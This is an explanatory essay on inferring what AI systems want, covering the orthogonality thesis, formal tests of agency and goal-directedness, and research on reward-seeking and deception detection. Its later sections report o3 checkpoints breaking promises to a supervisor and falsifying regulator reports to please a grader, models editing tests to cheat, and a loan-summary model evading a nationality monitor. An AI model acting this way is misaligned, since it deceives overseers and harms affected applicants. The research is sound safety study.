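The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, like two axes on a graph. Yampolskiy contrasts it with the common assumption that highly intelligent minds will all come to want the same thing.

A simple design supports the thesis. One part of a program predicts the result of each possible action, and another part chooses the action that leads to the most paperclips. If a programmer replaces "paperclips" with "healthy patients", the program has a different goal but predicts and plans just as well. A requirement that minds learn and infer doesn't exclude either version.

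The thesis allows almost any combination of intelligence and goals, but not every one, because some goals require a certain amount of intelligence. A thermostat can't aim at justice, for example, because it can't represent justice. The design also keeps predictions and goals in separate parts, which real systems may not do. It shows that a very intelligent system could have making paperclips as its only goal, but not that anyone is likely to build one.

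Yudkowsky's practical concern was people who expect any sufficiently advanced AI to discover the true morality, so that nobody has to program it in. One participant in the 2013 thread defended a version of this hope in three steps, arguing that many possible minds are rational and open to persuasion, that AI researchers are trying to build one, and that such a mind could work out morality or learn it from a persuasive argument. The participant thought critics had spent too much effort on the first step and too little on the third, which is the most doubtful. Even if all three are true, the mind would also have to *want* to act on what it had worked out. Critics can also question the second step, because researchers may try to build a persuadable mind and fail.

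### Whether anyone draws minds at random

The second step also suggests an objection to arguments from the size of the space of possible minds, which is that developers don't choose from that space at random. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such arguments to the mistake creationists make when they calculate how unlikely it is that a working protein would form by chance all at once, ignoring that natural selection builds new proteins by modifying ones that already work. AI developers likewise start from existing systems and train new ones on data that people have produced. A mind picked at random would be more like an untrained neural network, which produces only noise.

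Gyges accepts that the orthogonality thesis is roughly correct but objects to using it to predict what AI systems will want. Gyges quotes a warning that a superintelligence with randomly generated goals would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy, and a claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours no matter how people train it. Gyges argues that such a low probability would make sense only if developers were drawing goals more or less at random from a vast collection.

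Defenders can reply that the thesis was only ever about what is possible. That settles whether some argument would persuade every possible mind, because a single possible exception is enough to rule this out, even if nobody ever builds it. But it doesn't help anyone who uses the thesis to forecast disaster. Gyges accuses Yudkowsky and some of his readers of making that forecast, then retreating to the claim about possibility when challenged.

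A better reply to Gyges is that a system can know what people value without sharing those values, as Clippy does. A system that predicts human writing well must learn a great deal about human values, but it need not adopt them. Gyges grants that a system could learn values that concern humans and are bad for them, and that careless developers could still cause a catastrophe. How likely a trained system is to have such goals depends on how the training works. We can't determine it just from the number of possible goals or the fact that people wrote the training data.

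## What an AI's behaviour shows about its goals

We can learn about a trained system's goals by watching what it does, but the same actions usually fit more than one goal. For example, a device that bets on white after three reds may be predicting white and trying to win, or predicting red and trying to lose.

Observing more bets won't show which of these explanations is correct. A device that predicts by the rule of the opposite-colour urn and wants to win will always bet on the colour that has come up less often, and so will a device that predicts by Laplace's rule and wants to lose.

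A device that wanted to lose and chose sensibly would turn down the prize if we simply offered it. But a device might expect white, want to lose, and always do what it thinks will serve its wants worst. It would then bet on white and accept the prize, just like a device that wants to win. We could not tell these two apart by making more offers, because they would respond to every offer in the same way.

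### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that this difficulty is general. The paper is about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but its mathematics also applies to people watching a machine. A *policy* specifies what an agent would do in every situation. A *reward function* gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1 for how well the action serves what the agent wants. A *planner* turns reward functions into policies and includes all the agent's good reasoning, biases and false beliefs.

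At best, an observer learns an agent's whole policy, which is what it would do in every possible situation. Even then, behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, because a planner could ignore that reward function and still produce the same policy. All four pairs of planner and reward function in this table produce the same bets.

| What the device wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| The prize | It does what it expects to serve its wants best |
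| To avoid the prize | It does what it expects to serve its wants worst |
| Nothing | It bets on the colour that has come up less often, and would do so whatever it wanted |
| To bet on the colour that has come up less often | It does what serves its wants best |

Most people would choose the first row and call it the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't favour it. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair.

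In any pair that fits the behaviour, including the one we consider correct, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. A program for the pair therefore needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than even the simplest pair. But a program for the policy also needs only a short addition to describe the third row or the fourth, so those rows are always close to being the simplest. The second row reverses both parts of the first, which takes two minus signs, so the two rows are about equally complex.

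Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that for humans the correct pair is considerably more complex than its rivals, because it has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct pair would have to include the size of each such bias, whereas the third row only describes what people do.

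The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the correct pair has the shortest description. It assumes a reasonable language, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign need only short programs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

Choosing the wrong pair could be harmful. If a machine acts for someone whose reward function it doesn't know, then whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward function will be at least half of the largest possible.

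### Shared assumptions and a hand of poker

People work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they haven't learned from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which wants are likely and what counts as choosing reasonably well.

The principle of charity is an assumption of this kind. If we presume that the device chooses sensibly, we can reject the second row of the table. But if we presumed that agents always choose sensibly, we would have to say that everyone who misses a train wanted to miss it. We therefore need some idea of which mistakes are likely. People know a lot about each other's mistakes, partly because they make the same ones, but this knowledge may be a poor guide to a machine's mistakes.

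Another response is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a game of poker in which Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his confidence that he has the tens.

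Suppose we could read the procedure that Alice used. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half, she wants the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when that chance is *below* a half, she wants Bob to win. Both procedures lead to the same action here, so the action alone doesn't show which one she used.

This works only if we know what the parts of the procedure represent. A label such as "chance of winning" is no help if the number is her chance of losing. The predictor with an inverter raised the same problem, so we had to trace how it used its numbers. Researchers would have to trace this in a network with billions of weights and no labels.

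### Agents and devices

Some researchers have tried to define agents and goals precisely enough to measure them, without using the word "mind". Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting a system. A *device* description says how the system responds to each input. An *agent* description names a goal and says that the system usually does what best achieves it. The observer starts by giving each kind of description a probability of one half. After watching the system, the observer applies Bayes's rule:

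P(agent) = A / (A + D).

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, and D is its probability under the device descriptions.

A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "switch on the heating when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". One of the networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, looks much more like an agent. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well.

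Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving around a simulated maze with coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was only 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

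The same formulas apply to an anti-inductive bettor. Suppose it makes ten bets when red is ahead, all on white, and ten when white is ahead, all on red. A device description that treats the two situations separately requires learning two habits, and gives these bets a probability of 1/11 × 1/11, or 1/121. An agent description, on which the bettor wants the prize and expects draws from the opposite-colour urn, requires learning only how often the bettor makes mistakes, and gives the bets a probability of 1/21. The probability that the bettor is an agent is then 121/142, or about 85 per cent. If we instead use the device description "bet on the colour that is behind", which requires learning only one habit, the probability that the bettor is an agent falls to 50 per cent.

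We can't infer what the bettor wants from either figure. The formula allows any rate of mistakes from 0 to 100 per cent, so the bets could equally well come from a bettor that wants to lose and gets every choice wrong.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that a test based only on what a system actually does could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. They define agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

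In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares and can go left or right. The ice sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse knew this, it would choose left. If the cheese were still usually on the right but the ice sent the mouse the wrong way three times out of four, a mouse that knew this would choose left in order to end up on the right.

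An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its designers passes. Kenton and colleagues similarly argue that a trained AI system that only repeats a fixed policy is generally not an agent, but that the training process that produced the policy is one.

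Today's language models complicate this, because they can adapt without retraining. If a capable model is told in its prompt that a command now deletes files instead of saving them, it will usually stop using that command to save. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition for AI systems and calls the property "functional agency", to distinguish it from anything involving experience.

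To test the bettor, we could announce that the prize will now go to whoever names the colour that *doesn't* come up. A simple program that bets on the colour that has come up less often would not change its bet. If the bettor switches from white to red, it counts as an agent. But the switch doesn't show that it wants to win, because a bettor that expected red and wanted to lose would make the same switch.

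### A score for goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use a number to measure how goal-directed a system is, instead of classifying it as an agent or not. They also point out that Kenton and colleagues' classification depends on how the observer draws the causal diagram. For example, the same mouse may or may not count as an agent, depending on whether the diagram shows the rules of its world as separate variables.

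Their score measures how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They don't assume that the system pursues the goal well. In a single decision, the hypothesis gives each action a probability proportional to

exp(β × the action's expected value for the goal).

The number β (beta) represents the system's competence. A large positive β means the system nearly always picks the best action, zero means it picks at random, and a large negative β means it nearly always picks the worst. The observer uses whichever β best predicts the system's actions.

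Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best hypothesis gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 80 per cent. The average logarithm of the probability that this hypothesis gives to the mouse's actions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a random guess, the average is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions.

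A mouse that always ran *away* from the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that such a mouse is as unlikely to be behaving by accident as one that always finds the cheese. They mention that one could give the mouse that runs away a negative score instead.

An anti-inductive bettor's score depends on where the balls come from. If they come from an opposite-colour urn, the bettor always picks the likelier colour and scores 0.69 per bet for the goal of winning. If a fair coin decides the colours, neither colour is a better bet, and the score is zero. If red comes up three quarters of the time, the bettor soon bets on white every time, the worse choice, and scores 0.69 again.

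A rock has no options, so it scores zero. But if we treated the size of the rock in the pipe as a choice among ten sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe, the rock would get the highest possible score, ln 10, or about 2.3.

| | Orseau and colleagues: is it an agent? | Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt? | MacDermott and colleagues: score for a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Very probably not, if it is falling | No | 0, unless we count its size as a choice |
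| Thermostat | About as likely as not | No, but its designers would | 0.69 per decision for keeping the room near the chosen temperature |
| Anti-inductive bettor | 50 or 85 per cent, depending on the device description | Only if it changes its bets when the prize rule changes | 0.69 or 0 per bet for winning, depending on the source of the balls |

All three tests require the observer to decide something in advance, such as which descriptions to compare or which outcomes might be goals. If we allow any goal that concerns the text a language model writes, a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt gets the highest possible score, because we can say that it wanted to write exactly that. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on its own text would tell us little. The claim about the bettor in the fourth row of the table of planners is empty for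 the same reason.

The score also covers only the situations in which somebody has observed the system. Two possible goals may predict the same behaviour in those situations but different behaviour in others. To tell them apart, we need to put the system in a situation where their predictions differ.

### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

Developers train many language models by *reinforcement learning*, in which an automatic grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way might do what its developers intend, or it might do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

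*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two possibilities by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of one training run. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results may not hold for the released o3.

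The researchers used invented documents to implant beliefs, as Slocum and colleagues had done. One copy of a model read thousands of memos, articles and manuals implying that the grader preferred one style of programming and users preferred another. A second copy read documents implying the reverse. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. If both copies mostly wrote in the style they had learned the grader preferred, this suggested they were following the grader and not the users.

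The researchers didn't state the preferences in a prompt, because a model might not believe the prompt or might realise it was being tested. They also found that they had to give the grader an opponent. In an early trial, they had trained a model to please OpenAI's leaders and then taught it that European law favoured a certain style. The model concluded that the leaders must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it.

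The researchers compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. They trained 36 models from each of the four versions of o3, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three matters of style and two directions. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. This trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. The results changed much less between versions when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

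The effect was large when honesty was at stake. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the job while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
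|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high in one condition as in the other for the late version, and about twice as high for the early version. A second task, in which models could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

### From a taught belief to a goal

In this experiment, we infer a model's goal from its belief and its action. This assumes that the documents changed what the model believed, and that the model used the new belief when it acted. If a model learned what the grader prefers but didn't recall it while programming, its behaviour wouldn't change, even if its goal were a high score. Højmark and colleagues found that models often failed to recall the documents on some tasks, and had to adjust their method repeatedly to get reliable results. So if a model's behaviour doesn't change, we can't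 conclude that it doesn't care about its grader.

A large difference is better evidence, but it could have other explanations. The documents about the grader might have been more convincing than those about OpenAI's leaders. This could explain why a model sided with the grader, but not why later versions did so more, since every version read the same documents. Later versions might also have been better at absorbing documents in general. But then we would expect the results of conflicts between users and leaders to have changed as much as the results of those involving the grader, and they didn't.

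To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a particular party, and the method usually identified the right one. The main exception was a model trained to please users, which appeared to slightly favour the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested two models that another group, Redwood Research, had rewarded for passing programming tests by any means, and that had learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader's taste was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the same model without that training. In the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

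The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one family of models. The experiment also can't show why a model follows its grader. The model might seek approval for its own sake, or as a way to avoid further changes to itself.

The reversed pair also fits these results, since the late version of o3 could want to displease its grader and always choose the actions least likely to do so. We dismiss this explanation because we assume that a model able to write working programs can also choose actions that suit its goals. This reasonable assumption is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

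### When to say that a model believes something

Safety researchers want to build detectors that reveal when an AI is deliberately deceiving people. To test such a detector, they need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the right label depends on what the AI believes and wants. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adopt Dennett's intentional stance as a practical rule. They attribute a belief to a system only to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour.

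Knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps us work out the third. We can usually assume that animals want to eat, escape, fight or mate, so we can infer something about their beliefs from their actions. With language models, we are often unsure about both the beliefs and the desires, and we can't work out both from their actions alone.

A model's beliefs also change easily with the text in front of it. In one widely used test, a model is told that it is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House and that there has been a breach. When the president asks whether the documents are safe, the model can lie. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were safe, but it also described its straight back and steady voice, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed the situation was real or that it was trying to deceive anyone.

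In another case, Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. It said it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. The instruction may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying.

A third difficulty is that a model that only converses has no other actions to compare with what it says. If a man tells you the shop is closed and then walks there with a shopping bag, you have good reason to think he lied. If a chatbot contradicts itself, it is much harder to tell which statement it believed. Models that use tools and edit files also take actions that could conflict with what they say, but their behaviour is more complicated, so there are more ways to explain it.

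Training a model on invented documents doesn't avoid these problems. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers still have to check whether the model has the intended belief, using the same methods as for any other belief. This applies to the o3 experiment, where the change in behaviour is itself part of the evidence that the documents worked.

### Claims about wanting that can be tested

Under the practical rule, "the model wants X" is worth saying if it helps us predict what the model will do, especially in situations we haven't observed.

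We can test the claim that the late version of o3 wants to please its grader more than OpenAI's leaders. If the claim is true, reversing what the model believes about their preferences should make its behaviour follow what it now believes the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues found this on several programming and honesty tasks. They limit their conclusion to similar situations, and the model might behave differently in an ordinary conversation.

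Other claims are testable but go beyond the present evidence. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model was trained to summarise loan applications and rewarded for favouring certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any open mention of nationality, so the model described applicants from the other countries more critically. The claim that the model wants to deceive the monitor predicts that it would write differently if it believed nobody was checking. If it has only acquired a habit of describing some applicants harshly, it would write the same summaries either way. Similarly, the claim that o3 wants approval for its own sake predicts that it would still seek approval when this could no longer affect its training or anything else it cared about.

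The description "the model wants to write whatever it writes" fails because it fits every possible reply and so predicts none. "The bettor wants to lose but always chooses badly" does make predictions, but the same ones as "the bettor wants to win and chooses well". Only evidence from inside the bettor could give us a reason to prefer the stranger description, that the bettor wants to lose.

Someone who says that a model wants approval may also mean that it feels a longing for it. The experiments described here don't test that, because a model that felt nothing could break the same promises to get the same grader's approval.
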